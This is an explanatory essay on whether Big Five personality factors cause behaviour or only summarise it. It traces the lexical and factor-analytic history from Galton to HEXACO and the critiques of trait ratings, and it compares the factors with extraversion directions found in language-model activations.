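# Are personality factors causes or summaries? The Big Five dispute and persona directions in language models

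## Trait factors, persona directions and what it would mean for either to be real

Extraversion is the personality trait on which talkative, outgoing people score high and quiet, reserved people score low. It is one of the Big Five, the broad dimensions that personality psychologists most often use to describe how people differ. The other four are agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (neuroticism is its low end) and openness to experience. Psychologists compute a person's extraversion from answers to a questionnaire. Researchers now compute a quantity they also call extraversion for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, from the numbers inside a model as it processes text. Psychologists have disputed for decades whether the human score measures something that makes people sociable or only summarizes how sociable they are, and the same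 question applies to the quantity computed from a model.

### A score from a person's answers

A personality inventory is a standardised questionnaire. One that appears in dozens of published studies comes from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of statements. This inventory has 50 statements, ten for each of the Big Five, and respondents rate how accurately each one describes them, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). Five of the ten extraversion statements count towards the trait, such as "Am the life of the party" and "Start conversations", and five count against it, such as "Keep in the background". The scorer reverses the answers to the second five, so that a 1 becomes a 5, then adds up all ten to get an extraversion score between 10 and 50.

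Adding the answers makes sense only if they tend to rise and fall together, which researchers usually measure with the correlation, a number between −1 and 1. To compute it for two statements, they express each person's answers as distances from the average answer to each statement, in units of the typical spread. They then multiply each person's two distances and average the products across many people. If people who are above average on "Start conversations" tend to be above average on "Feel comfortable around people" too, most of the products are positive and so is the correlation. A correlation of 1 means that either answer determines the other exactly, while 0 means that a straight-line prediction of one from the other does no better than guessing the average.

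By the IPIP's figures, the ten extraversion statements correlate .40 with one another on average. This is modest, since two answers that correlate at .40 share 16 per cent of their variance (the square of .40). The total is far steadier than any single answer because the quirks of individual statements partly cancel out. Coefficient alpha, an index of how well the total would agree with a total from ten other statements of the same sort, is .87 for this scale. It follows almost directly from the number of statements and their average correlation: 10 × .40 / (1 + 9 × .40) = .87. A scale can therefore have a high alpha even if its statements correlate weakly, provided there are enough of them. Another IPIP extraversion scale has twenty statements that correlate only .24 on average, and its alpha is still .85. Neither alpha nor the average correlation explains why the answers go together.

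### A direction in a model's activations

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe how a language model processes text. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vector then passes through a series of layers (80 in Llama 3 70B, an openly available model from Meta). In each layer, one component, called attention, updates the vector with information from earlier in the text, and another updates it by combining and enriching the information already there. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token that might come next. The system uses these probabilities to draw a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The vector at a given layer is called the activation at that layer.

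A list of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper. A list of several thousand marks a point in a space nobody can draw, but the geometry works the same way, and a direction is an arrow in that space. Suppose, with only two numbers, that a model's activations average (7, 9) when it writes as an outgoing person and (1, 1) when it writes as a reserved one. Subtracting the second from the first gives (6, 8), an arrow that points from reserved to outgoing. If a new piece of text gives an activation of (5, 5), a perpendicular from that point meets the arrow 56 per cent of the way from the reserved average to the outgoing one. Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, do this calculation with real activations for each of the Big Five to locate a model that has received a neutral prompt (a prompt is the text someone gives the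 model).

There is a route that runs through the inventory itself. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer the IPIP's 50 statements as each of 406 fictional characters, Huckleberry Finn and Cersei Lannister among them, and explain every answer briefly. Each character thereby got an extraversion score. The explanations then served as character descriptions: the model had to stay consistent with them while it answered ten unrelated questions, some of them personal and some as bland as naming the primary colours. Frising and Balcells recorded the activations at every layer, averaged them over characters with the same score, and fitted the equation

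score ≈ w · a + b

where *a* is the averaged activation, *b* a constant and *w* a list of weights, one for each number in the activation. The list *w* is the extraversion direction. One caution about the scores it predicts is that they came from the model too. They fall within the range of some 300,000 human respondents, which makes them plausible as a set. It does not make Huckleberry Finn's score correct.

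### How a model comes to answer in character

All of this requires a system with more than one manner of speaking, and language models acquire many. During pre-training, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict how books, articles, forum threads and other documents continue. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that predicting text about people well requires some model of those people. In their example, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. A plausible next sentence depends on what David wants and what Linda does not know.

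In the second phase, post-training, developers show the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant" and adjust it to make helpful and accurate replies more likely. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a short version for lay readers, concludes that the user is in an important sense talking to a character in a story that the AI generates. On this account, post-training refines one persona out of a large repertoire, though Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account covers. Beckmann and Butlin contrast it with an older "simulator" view, which treats every character, including the Assistant, as a passing product of role-play. On either view, "the model's extraversion" could refer to the Assistant or to whatever character the prompt has called up.

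### Cause, summary or device

Suppose Anna starts conversations, feels comfortable around people and talks to many different guests at parties, and Ben does none of these things. Across thousands of people, answers to questions about these three things correlate. Saying that extraversion accounts for this correlation could mean at least three things.

One might mean that extraversion is a cause. Anna has more of something than Ben, perhaps a nervous system that finds company more rewarding, and it raises all three of her answers. Extraversion is then a common cause, and statisticians call it a latent variable because nobody observes it directly. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden explained in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that, under such a model, the answers should no longer correlate among people with exactly the same level of the latent variable. Trait realism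 is the view that such a variable exists whether or not anyone measures it, and helps produce the behaviour.

On another view, the pattern is real but no underlying trait of extraversion causes it. Anna happened to feel at ease in company when she was young, so she went to more parties, where she got practice at starting conversations and became more at ease. Extraversion is a name for the resulting bundle of habits, much as socioeconomic status is for income, education and neighbourhood. Borsboom and colleagues use socioeconomic status as their example of a variable that summarises its indicators, because a pay rise increases a person's status, but it would be odd to say that the status caused the pay rise. The summary can still be accurate or inaccurate, because Anna and Ben do differ in the way it describes.

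The remaining view is instrumentalism, which judges the score only by whether it is useful. An employer who wants to know which applicants will last in a sales job finds that the sum of the ten answers predicts it. If another weighting of the answers predicted better, the employer would switch. On this view, there is no further fact about which weighting captures Anna's true extraversion. Instrumentalists don't explain why sociable answers go together. For them, the correlation just makes it practical to replace ten numbers with one. Borsboom and colleagues, who argue for realism, object that this leaves the success of the predictions unexplained.

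Correlations alone do not settle which view is right, or even what sort of thing a latent variable would be. Borsboom and colleagues point out that a model with five continuous factors and a model with six distinct types of person can imply the same correlations. The views differ over what would happen if someone intervened. Suppose Ben takes a course that trains him to start conversations. If extraversion is purely a common cause, he will start more of them but feel no more comfortable around people than before, because the course changed an effect and left the cause alone. If the habits reinforce one another, he should become more comfortable with practice. The instrumentalist can accept either result and will only want to check that the sum still predicts.

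All of this also applies to a direction in a language model. When a model writes as an outgoing character, invitations, exclamation marks and questions to the listener tend to appear together. Later layers may use the activation's position along the extraversion direction to adjust all three. Or the model may have a separate tendency for each, which occur together because they do in human writing, and the direction is merely their average. One can also use the direction to detect outgoing text without deciding which explanation is right. Frising and Balcells raise a version of this doubt about their own result. They note that a Big Five trait already groups rather different statements, and that their directions then average over statements and characters. A trait might therefore occupy several dimensions of the activation space rather than a single line.

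### What the scores vary across

Every correlation is calculated across some unit of variation. In most research with inventories, that unit is the person. The IPIP's instructions build in a comparison between people by asking respondents to describe themselves in relation to others of the same sex and roughly the same age. Researchers studying language models can choose among more units, and the same two sociable answers can correlate for quite different reasons depending on the unit they choose.

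| Unit of variation | What it means if "starts conversations" and "is comfortable around people" correlate |
|---|---|
| Persons | People who start more conversations than others are also more comfortable than others |
| Occasions in one person's life | On days when Anna starts more conversations than usual, she is also more comfortable than usual |
| Models | Some language models give both answers more strongly than other models do |
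| Characters or prompts within one model | Prompts that bring out one answer tend to bring out the other |
| Repeated runs of one prompt | When chance in the choice of tokens pushes one answer up, the other rises as well |

Psychologists call the first row a between-person relation and the second a within-person relation. For height, the two match. Someone who puts on platform shoes can reach the same shelf as a person who is taller by that amount. Borsboom and colleagues argue that researchers can't simply assume such a match for psychological traits. They cite simulations in which individuals had different structures, with one person varying along a single dimension, another along two, and so on. A model with only one or two dimensions still gave an excellent fit to the whole group's data. So a factor that describes how Anna differs from Ben may not describe what goes on in Anna.

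With language models, the corresponding mistake is to treat differences between prompts as differences between models. Frising and Balcells' 406 characters were all played by one model, Llama, and the direction describes how those performances differ. It carries no information about whether Llama is more extraverted than some other model. Ma and colleagues also complain that small changes in a prompt's wording can substantially shift a model's questionnaire scores, even though the model itself has not changed. According to the IPIP, by contrast, the order of the statements and the number of answer options have little effect on human respondents' results. Those changes are milder than rewording, so the two observations are not strictly comparable, but they do suggest that a score from a single prompt is weaker evidence about a model than a completed inventory is about a person.

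### Why compare the two

Personality factors in people and persona directions in language models (directions that correspond to character traits) both start from ordinary trait words. In 1992 the American psychologist Lewis Goldberg published 100 adjectives as markers of the Big Five, and the IPIP's 50 statements are meant to measure the same factors with sentences. The IPIP extraversion scale correlates .73 with Goldberg's adjectives. Researchers who build persona directions also begin with a trait's name or description, then write prompts around it. The extraversion direction that Frising and Balcells fitted to fictional characters also separated adjectives typical of extraverts from those typical of introverts, most cleanly in the middle to late layers.

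The methods are also similar. A psychologist compresses many ratings into a few factors, and a researcher on language models averages many activations and subtracts one average from another, or fits a line through the activations. Both procedures keep what many answers or texts have in common and discard the rest, and both produce a variable even if no single thing underlies it. Psychologists have debated that risk for decades, so their arguments are worth trying on language models. Two obvious differences complicate the transfer. Language models learned from text in which people already described one another with words like "outgoing" and "shy", so that vocabulary may have shaped the direction. Researchers can also add a chosen amount of a direction to a model's activations while it writes, and psychologists can't run that experiment on a person.

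## From dictionary words to five factors, 1884 to 1993

Before psychologists can measure how people differ, they must decide which differences to ask about. The researchers who arrived at the Big Five took their questions from the dictionary. They relied on the lexical hypothesis, the claim that the most important differences in how people deal with one another become single words in some or all of the world's languages (Goldberg, *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, 1993). For example, if it matters whether a neighbour pays his debts, people will have a word for neighbours who do. The hypothesis concerns what a vocabulary covers, so it leaves open whether each word names a separate thing inside a person, and it gives no rule for reducing thousands of words to five factors.

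### Counting the words

In *Measurement of Character* (1884), the English scientist Francis Galton sampled pages from the index of Roget's *Thesaurus* and estimated that the book contained at least a thousand words for character. He noted that each word had its own shade of meaning but shared much of its meaning with others. Goldberg suggests that Galton was among the first scientists to recognise the lexical hypothesis. That reading is generous, because Galton wanted only a rough number and did not claim that the thesaurus covered everything important.

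Galton concluded that a person's character as a whole is something definite and durable that shapes their conduct, because he had seen sons repeat their fathers' failures and virtues, and twins act alike even when apart. But he warned readers not to treat courage, sociability and miserliness as separate entities, because they never act alone.

John et al. (2008) trace the systematic use of dictionaries to writers in the 1920s and 1930s, among them Ludwig Klages and Franziska Baumgarten, who worked on German. The American psychologists Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert compiled the list that mattered most for the Big Five. In 1936 they went through the roughly 400,000 words of *Webster's New International Dictionary*, picked out 17,953 that could distinguish one person's behaviour from another's, and sorted them into four columns.

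| Column | Words | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stable traits | 4,504 | aggressive, introverted, sociable |
| Temporary states | 4,541 | frantic, rejoicing |
| Social evaluations | 5,226 | worthy, insignificant |
| Everything else, including physique and talents | 3,682 | lean, gifted |

Most researchers who used Allport and Odbert's list began with the stable traits, which left out three-quarters of the words. Odbert had sorted the words into four columns. Three other judges also tried the sorting and agreed only about 47 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for random guessing. Allport and Odbert presented the result as somewhat arbitrary and unfinished.

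They also questioned what the words denote. As Cattell reports in *The Description of Personality* (1943), they pointed out that people in each period coin words for the qualities they care about. Presbyterians coined "selfish", for example, and "sincere" and "bigoted" came from the Reformation. They added that "many traits never receive a name". A dictionary word is therefore good evidence of what some group of speakers once cared about, but weaker evidence of how people differ.

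### From 4,504 words to 35 scales

Raymond Cattell, a British psychologist then at Harvard, knew these objections and went ahead. He assumed that language already had words for every aspect of personality that has ever been important, interesting or useful to people. He replied that selfishness surely existed before the Presbyterians, and that people had a word for it. In his view, a trait usually has no name because speakers found it too narrow to need one. He conceded that people name behaviour that affects other people, and so have few words for behaviour that affects only objects, such as how heavily someone sits in a chair or how they change gear in a car.

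A psychologist and a student of literature did the first reduction for him. Working separately for two or three months, they grouped words that an educated person would treat as interchangeable. They removed several hundred words that were too vague ("haltless"), too figurative ("puffy", "macaronic") or too rare, and added a few hundred others, mostly from the temporary states, such as "grateful" and "rebellious". Their lists were much alike, but some groups of synonyms overlapped, and they had to choose an arbitrary point at which to separate them. They settled their disagreements in discussion with other psychologists and ended with about 160 groups, mostly pairs of opposites.

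The group around "talkative" had 48 synonyms and the group around "clever" had six. Cattell gave each group one place on his list. Keeping every word would have given talkativeness eight times the weight of cleverness, and he thought the number of synonyms was a poor guide to importance, since English speakers readily coin new slang for being drunk or short of money. He then added interests, abilities and the personality types that earlier psychologists had described. Nearly all the types were already on the list, and the total came to 171.

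Cattell used ratings for the next reduction. He had an acquaintance judge each of 100 adults as above or below average on all 171 variables, computed the 14,535 correlations between pairs, and laid them out on a table 14 feet square. He counted a set of variables as a cluster only if every pair in it correlated at .45 or more. He listed 60 clusters, plus seven smaller ones, and acknowledged that clusters naturally overlap and that whether two of them count as one depends on the cut-off. According to Johnson's *Five Strong and Recurrent Personality Factors*, he then compared the 67 with clusters from about a dozen published rating studies and kept the 35 that other investigators had confirmed. This favoured whatever psychologists were already studying. Most of the work of the next twenty years drew on these 35 clusters, each expressed as a scale between opposites such as "silent" and "talkative".

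### What a factor is

Thirty-five scales have 595 correlations between them, far too many to take in. In factor analysis, the researcher tries to account for them with a few unobserved variables, the factors. With a single factor, the model for each item is

answer = loading × factor + unique part

The answers and the factor are both expressed in standard units, as when calculating a correlation. The loading is how strongly the item is related to the factor. The unique part is everything else that affects the answer, such as an odd word in the statement or a careless reply. The model assumes that the unique parts are unrelated to the factor and to one another.

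The product of one person's answers to two items is the sum of four terms. One term is the two loadings times the square of the factor. The other three each contain a unique part, and they average zero over many people. The square of the factor averages 1 because the factor is in standard units. The correlation of two items is the average product of their answers, so it equals the product of their loadings.

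Take three statements: "Start conversations", "Feel comfortable around people" and "Talk to a lot of different people at parties". Suppose that their loadings on one factor are .8, .7 and .6. The correlations must then be

.8 × .7 = .56

.8 × .6 = .48

.7 × .6 = .42

A researcher has only the correlations and must work backwards. To find the loading of "Start conversations", multiply the two correlations that involve it and divide by the one that does not:

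.56 × .48 / .42 = .64

The loadings of the other two statements cancel out, leaving .64, the square of the loading we want, so the loading is .8. The same steps give .7 and .6 for the other two statements. The square of each loading is the share of that answer's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 64, 49 and 36 per cent respectively.

Three items cannot test the model, because three correlations will nearly always yield three loadings, whatever produced them. A fourth item makes a test possible. If its loading is .5, it correlates at .40, .35 and .30 with the others. The square of the first loading can now be calculated in two more ways, as .56 × .40 / .35 and .48 × .40 / .30, and both again give .64. Suppose instead that the third and fourth items correlated at .50, perhaps because both mention parties. The last calculation would then give about .38, making the loading .62 instead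 of .80, and one factor would no longer be enough to explain the correlations. In real data the answers never agree exactly, so the analyst has to judge how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

### Components and factors

A principal component is calculated differently from the same correlations. The first component is the weighted sum of the items that captures as much of their total variance as possible, without setting aside the variance unique to each item. Each of the three statements has a variance of 1, so the total is 3 units. The first component captures about 1.98 units (its eigenvalue), or 66 per cent. The factor accounts for only .64 + .49 + .36 = 1.49 units, or 50 per cent.

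The loadings on the component are also higher, at about .85, .82 and .77. Each statement is part of the weighted sum, so its loading partly reflects variance it doesn't share with the other statements. Multiplying the first two component loadings gives about .70, but the two statements correlate at only .56. Multiplying the first two factor loadings gives exactly .56.

The difference shrinks as the number of items grows. For ten statements that all correlate at .40, about the average for the IPIP's extraversion scale, each loading is .63 on the factor and .68 on the component. Many researchers have therefore treated the two methods as interchangeable, but the methods rest on different assumptions. Three unrelated items still have a first component, which captures a third of their variance, but there is no reason to posit a common factor for them. Later critics also argued that a weighted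 sum of people's answers cannot cause those answers.

### Turning the axes

With two or more factors, the correlations no longer determine the loadings. Each item now has a loading on every factor. If the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation between two items is the product of their loadings on one factor plus the product of their loadings on the other. Consider three made-up items and two equally good sets of loadings:

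| Item | Loadings on the original factors | Loadings after a turn of 37 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Talkative | .64 and .48 | .80 and .00 |
| Anxious | −.42 and .56 | .00 and .70 |
| Confident | .66 and .12 | .60 and −.30 |

The original loadings imply a correlation between "talkative" and "confident" of .64 × .66 + .48 × .12 = .48. After the turn it is .80 × .60 + .00 × −.30, which is also .48. The other two correlations also stay the same. If we plot each item as a point with its two loadings as coordinates, the correlations depend only on the points' distances from the centre and the angles between them, and turning the axes changes neither. Turning the axes by any other amount would also preserve the correlations, so infinitely many pairs of factors fit the data equally well.

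Analysts therefore need another reason to prefer one position. The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed "simple structure", in which each item has high loadings on few factors and loadings near zero on the rest. The right-hand column of the table is closer to simple structure, and its factors are easier to name, because one looks like sociability and the other like anxiety. Varimax, a formula from the 1950s, finds such a position automatically by making the squared loadings on each factor as unequal as possible. Analysts who want uncorrelated factors keep the axes at right angles, or orthogonal. Thurstone and Cattell preferred oblique rotation, in which the axes can meet at other angles and the factors can correlate.

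The choice of axes can change what the factors seem to be about. The social psychologist Dean Peabody separated description from praise by building sets of four words, such as "thrifty", "stingy", "generous" and "extravagant". "Thrifty" and "stingy" describe similar behavior with money, but only "thrifty" is a compliment. He arrived at a dimension of general evaluation and two descriptive ones, assertiveness and impulse control. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, found variants of the Big Five in seven datasets with 57 scales, then transformed the three largest factors into general evaluation plus two descriptive dimensions. Goldberg said he found Peabody's model beautiful and the Big Five "an aesthetic nightmare". Correlations can't decide between the two models, so if the factors are supposed to be causes, other evidence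 has to show which axes they lie on.

### Five factors from Cattell's scales

Cattell factor-analyzed ratings on his scales in work published in 1945 and 1947, finding 11 factors in one study and 12 in another. Donald Fiske found five in 1949, using ratings of trainee clinical psychologists by themselves, one another and the staff. Fiske used only 22 of the scales and shortened some of them. For example, he cut a scale that ran from "sophisticated, intelligent, assertive" to "simple, stupid, submissive" to just "assertive" and "submissive".

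Two US Air Force researchers, Tupes and Christal, tried to explain the discrepancy in *Recurrent Personality Factors Based on Trait Ratings* (1961). They reanalysed eight tables of correlations from six groups of people, including Cattell's students and Fiske's trainees. The raters included officer candidates and experienced psychiatrists, and some had known the people they rated for three days, others for a year or more. Johnson reports that Tupes and Christal mainly suspected that the discrepancy came from rotation, because Cattell had used oblique rotation and Fiske orthogonal. They used orthogonal rotation throughout and found the same five factors every time: Surgency (their name for extraversion), Agreeableness, Dependability, Emotional Stability and Culture. The scale from "silent" to "talkative" loaded at least .5 on Surgency in all eight analyses, and the scale from "worrying" to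 "placid" loaded at least .6 on Emotional Stability.

The eight analyses were less independent than they sound, because Tupes and Christal knew which scale was which while they rotated the axes, and they aimed for a similar structure in every sample. They first found the five factors among 790 officer candidates. For each of the other tables, they began by extracting five factors, and in at least one case they chose these to match the original five. They acknowledged that an analyst can reach a preconceived structure with a little "forcing". As a check on one of the eight tables, from a group of staff-school officers, they had a computer rotate the factors by the varimax formula, which did not depend on their judgement. But rotation cannot make unrelated scales correlate, so they did not simply invent the groupings.

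Culture was the weakest of the five factors, and it split in two in the only female sample, a group of students. Tupes and Christal had rotated twelve factors for that sample, more than for any other, so the split may reflect the number of factors as much as the students' sex. Johnson notes that no later study has found evidence of different basic factors for men and women.

Culture also got its name because Cattell had left out intellect. He had written scales for it but, as Goldberg explains, replaced them in 1947 with an intelligence test, which he dropped from later studies. The remaining scales were about being cultured, polished and artistic. When researchers put words for intellect back in, Goldberg thought "Intellect" was a better name for the factor, while Robert McCrae and Paul Costa, who developed a widely used personality inventory, called it Openness to Experience.

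Warren Norman, a psychologist at the University of Michigan, brought the Air Force result into a mainstream journal in 1963. He picked the four scales that he thought best represented each of the five factors, collected new peer ratings, and found the same five factors. The correlations therefore held up among new people, but twenty scales chosen to represent five factors could hardly have produced a sixth. Norman suspected that a better sample of English words would reveal more than five.

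### How many factors to keep

A researcher can extract as many factors as the number of items allows, and must decide where to stop. A common rule is to keep components with an eigenvalue above 1, since a component below that captures less variance than a single item. The three sociable statements have eigenvalues of about 1.98, .59 and .43, so the rule keeps one component. Another method is to plot the eigenvalues in order of size and stop where the curve flattens. In parallel analysis, researchers generate random answers for the same number of people and items, and keep only the components whose eigenvalues exceed those from the random data.

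As early as 1961, Tupes and Christal complained that there were twenty-odd mathematical criteria of this kind and that they often conflicted. They turned the axes to shrink the weak factors. In six of the eight tables, they reduced every factor beyond the fifth until it had no loading above .30, a limit they called arbitrary. They warned that such decisions can affect both the number and the nature of the factors a researcher reports.

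John Digman, of the University of Hawaii, looked for a number of factors that would repeat across datasets. In the 1960s he found eight, and then ten, in teachers' ratings of children, and he still believed in at least ten as late as 1977. The next year, while preparing a course, he checked the correlations from several classic studies and discovered clerical errors in two of Cattell's tables. When he rotated six or more factors, they did not match from one study to the next, but five matched closely. Goldberg describes Digman as a critic converted by the evidence. That evidence was narrower than it looks, though, because the tables included those of Tupes and Christal and of Norman, whose scales all came from Cattell's 35.

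Studies that find five factors do not always find the same five. In 1934, Thurstone also needed only five factors to account for how 1,300 raters had each used 60 adjectives to describe someone they knew. Goldberg considers that choice of adjectives too idiosyncratic to have produced the present Big Five. The number of factors can also change with the items. In a 1976 Japanese study, students' ratings on Norman's scales produced five factors like his, but ratings on a different set of behaviour descriptions produced only three.

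### Back to the dictionary

To test his suspicion that there were more factors, Norman went back to the words. PIE Lab's *Documentation of Trait Descriptive Adjective and Type Nouns (TDATN)* reproduces his account of punching each of Allport and Odbert's words onto its own computer card. He added terms from the 1961 edition of the dictionary, for a total of 18,125. He then removed words that were obscure, obsolete, purely evaluative or about physique, which left about 2,800. Further cuts, for unfamiliarity and similar reasons, left 1,431. Norman sorted these but never ran the analysis to look for more factors.

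From about 1975 to 1985, Lewis Goldberg, a colleague of both Norman and Peabody, had people describe themselves and their peers on large sets of adjectives. He found a slightly different version of the five factors each time. He published none of these structural analyses because he had no notation to describe how the versions differed. Digman (1997) writes that psychologists virtually ignored the five-factor model until several investigators rediscovered it in the 1980s.

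In 1990 Goldberg reported an analysis of students' self-ratings on Norman's 1,431 adjectives, combined into 75 groups of related words. Ten different methods of extraction and rotation gave almost identical sets of five factors. But Norman had sorted the words under the high and low ends of the five factors before dividing them into groups, so the variables favored a five-factor result. Goldberg's next analysis, which avoided this problem, covered 479 common adjectives in 133 groups of synonyms, with two samples of self-ratings and two of peer ratings. The five factors appeared in all four samples, and no further factor did so consistently. This is better evidence than Norman's twenty scales, because a sixth factor could have appeared. Goldberg drew his 100 marker adjectives of 1992 from this work.

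All these pools still lacked most of the words Norman had set aside. In a 1987 study, Auke Tellegen and Niels Waller kept evaluative words such as "awful" and "excellent" and found seven factors. Goldberg's finding holds for the English trait words that remain after researchers remove words for moods, roles, physique, and plain praise or blame.

### A sixth factor from other languages

If the lexical hypothesis is right and the five factors are not specific to English, dictionaries of other languages should lead to the same factors. *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* (Saucier, 2009) describes the procedure. Researchers take a broad sample of frequently used personality words from a dictionary, ask people to rate themselves or acquaintances on them, and factor-analyse the ratings. They do this separately for each language, without translating the English list.

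In Johnson's summary, German gave nearly the same five factors as English, and Dutch, Polish, Czech and Turkish gave very similar ones. Italian, Hungarian and Korean studies produced two Agreeableness factors, one ranging from peaceful to irritable and the other from sincere to selfish. Hebrew and Filipino gave seven factors, one of them a mixture of undesirable traits. A later review added languages as different as Arabic, Chinese and Maa, and most studies yielded five or six factors that researchers could interpret. Extraversion, Agreeableness and Conscientiousness were the most likely to appear in any given language.

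The best candidate for a sixth factor is Honesty-Humility, with words like "sincere" and "modest" at one end and "sly" and "greedy" at the other. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee, who first proposed it from Korean data, reported with colleagues in 2004 that studies in seven languages had found a similar set of six factors. Their model is called HEXACO, after Honesty-Humility, Emotionality, eXtraversion, Agreeableness, Conscientiousness and Openness to experience. It also places two of the older axes differently, so a quick temper counts towards low Agreeableness in HEXACO but mainly towards Neuroticism in the Big Five.

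The result is some evidence against fixing the number of factors at five, but it doesn't rule out the five-factor model. Ashton and Lee's seven languages included German, Dutch and Polish, in which researchers had also found the Big Five. Similar data can therefore support either model, depending on whether the analyst stops at five factors or goes on to six. The six-factor studies also found that the sixth factor is similar across languages, which is the test Digman had used to reject it.

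Cattell's selection helps to explain why the early studies missed an honesty factor. Only one of his 35 scales, from "unscrupulous" to "conscientious", was clearly about honesty, and in Tupes and Christal's tables it loads on both Dependability and Agreeableness. Estimating the loadings on a separate factor takes at least three related items, so honesty had little chance of emerging from those scales. Cattell's selection does not explain Goldberg's results, which came from a much wider choice of words. English may have fewer everyday adjectives for honesty than Korean or Italian, or the factor may be too weak in English to appear consistently across samples.

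## Whether the factors belong to people or to words, 1965 to 1990

The Big Five came from ratings, and raters draw on both some knowledge of the person and their beliefs about which traits go together. Most people who hear that a stranger is talkative will expect the stranger to be sociable too. Psychologists call such a set of expectations an implicit personality theory. If raters rely on it heavily, a factor analysis of their ratings will recover their theory, whether or not it is true of the people they rated.

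The factor model can fit ratings equally well whether the factor is a trait of the people being rated or a guess in the rater's head. Suppose a rater has seen only Anna's smile, guesses from it how outgoing she is, and fills in all the related scales from that guess. If the guess has a loading of .8 on "talkative" and .7 on "sociable", the two ratings will correlate at .56 across many such strangers, just as they would if people's real extraversion had those loadings.

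### Ratings of strangers

Passini and Norman tried this with real strangers in *A Universal Conception of Personality Structure?* (1966). Their students had spent less than 15 minutes in the same room and had not spoken to one another. They rated each other on the twenty scales Norman had given to acquaintances in 1963, and much the same five factors appeared.

The students could learn something from clothes, posture and expression, but a few silent minutes reveal little about whether someone is responsible or gives up easily. Their ratings still produced a factor for conscientiousness. Norman's choice of scales made this easier, because a student who thought a stranger looked responsible would probably have called him persevering too. The result does not show whether the students' beliefs were correct, because strangers and friends would also produce the same factors if people in general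 do vary in the way that strangers expect.

### Factors without any people

In *Trait Psychology and Componential Analysis* (1965), the anthropologist Roy D'Andrade had judges compare the meanings of the words on Norman's scales rather than rate people. The words fell into much the same groups as they had in ratings of people. D'Andrade's collaborator Shweder (2020), in *Roy G. D'Andrade*, recalls the essay's opening warning that scientists easily confuse statements about language with statements about the world. D'Andrade thought psychologists had made this mistake with personality. In his view, English speakers group "talkative", "adventurous" and "sociable" under extraversion mainly because the words have similar meanings, though someone who keeps to himself most of the time may still talk a great deal at a dinner party.

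Rosenberg, Nelson and Vivekananthan (1968), in *A Multidimensional Approach to the Structure of Personality Impressions*, mapped people's beliefs about traits more directly. They had students sort trait words into groups, each describing one person the student knew. Words often grouped together counted as close, and multidimensional scaling placed the words on a map whose distances fitted the sorting as well as possible. Other students rated how socially and intellectually desirable each word was, and the researchers used regression to find the direction on the map that best fitted each set of ratings. (Frising and Balcells used regression similarly to find an extraversion direction in a language model's activations.) One direction ran from words like "warm" to words like "cold", and the other from words like "scientific" to words like "foolish".

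Two axes of praise and blame are very different from five factors, so the structure of people's beliefs, like the structure of ratings, depends on the words and the task. It can also depend on who is judging. In a similar study at Princeton, the social and intellectual axes were enough to describe freshmen's judgements, but seniors' judgements needed a third axis for what people at Princeton found socially desirable.

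### Memory against a record of behaviour

To find out whether such beliefs are false, researchers need a record of what people did. Theodore Newcomb had made one at a summer camp for boys and reported it in 1931. Observers recorded instances of behaviour that reflected extraversion or introversion, and also rated the boys on the same behaviours. Romer and Revelle (1984), in *Personality Traits*, reprint the correlations among five of the behaviours for 30 boys. The correlations average about .16 in the records and .76 in the ratings. In the records, boys who talked a lot at the table were hardly more likely than others to express delight or disapproval loudly (.08), but in the ratings the two behaviours correlated at .92.

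Shweder and D'Andrade added a third measurement, similarity of meaning. Each pair of behaviours then has three numbers: the correlation in the records, the correlation in the ratings, and how similar people judge the two descriptions to be. These sets of numbers can then be correlated with each other across all the pairs. In 1979 they reviewed seven such studies. On average, the ratings correlated with similarity of meaning at .75, but the records correlated with it at only .26 and with the ratings at about .25.

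Shweder and D'Andrade called their explanation the systematic distortion hypothesis. Raters cannot remember hundreds of acts, so when they rate Anna, they fill the gaps with behaviours that resemble the ones they remember. They mistake "what is like what" for "what goes with what", and their ratings correlate even if the acts did not. Psychologists then factor-analyse the ratings and find broad traits such as extraversion, which on this view are largely an illusion. Shweder and D'Andrade did not deny that people differ in stable ways. One boy might talk more than another at every meal, but that wouldn't mean he was also louder or more adventurous.

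The hypothesis fitted with a wider criticism of traits by the psychologist Walter Mischel, who argued in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) that different signs of the same trait correlate weakly in observed behaviour. Shweder gives the example of dependency. Children who often seek help from a teacher are not typically the ones who seek attention or physical nearness, yet the three behaviours correlate in ratings made from memory. Systematic distortion would explain why psychologists who relied on ratings had missed the weak correlations in behaviour.

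In 1977 Shweder also made the much stronger claim that normal adults lack a concept of correlation. He likened their judgements of personality to magical thinking, such as treating ringworm with fowl excrement because the two look alike. The comparisons of records and ratings do not support his claim about correlation, since people can misreport a correlation and still understand what one is.

### One label for each act

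All of this depends on the records being accurate. Block, Weiss and Thorne objected in 1979 that the correlations change with how researchers define the behaviours, and that counting acts is not enough to measure a complex psychological concept. Shweder and D'Andrade replied, in a passage that Romer and Revelle quote, that this was "true but beside the point". They were testing memory, not designing a personality test, and they needed a simple, direct record to tell whether memory had distorted anything. Their answer is fair only if the simple record does not itself distort the correlations.

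Romer and Revelle argued that recording only one label per act hides the similarity between traits. Observers usually give each act the label that fits best. "Why don't you try the other door?" is both advice and a suggestion, but an observer who ticks "suggests" leaves "advises" blank. For example, eight traits can be arranged in a circle, with "dominant" next to "extraverted" and opposite "submissive". If an observer sees one clear example of each trait and gives it a single label, any two traits will correlate at −1/7 (about −.14), however similar they are. If the observer instead scores every act on all eight traits, from 2 for the best fit down to −2 for its opposite, neighbours such as "dominant" and "extraverted" correlate at .67.

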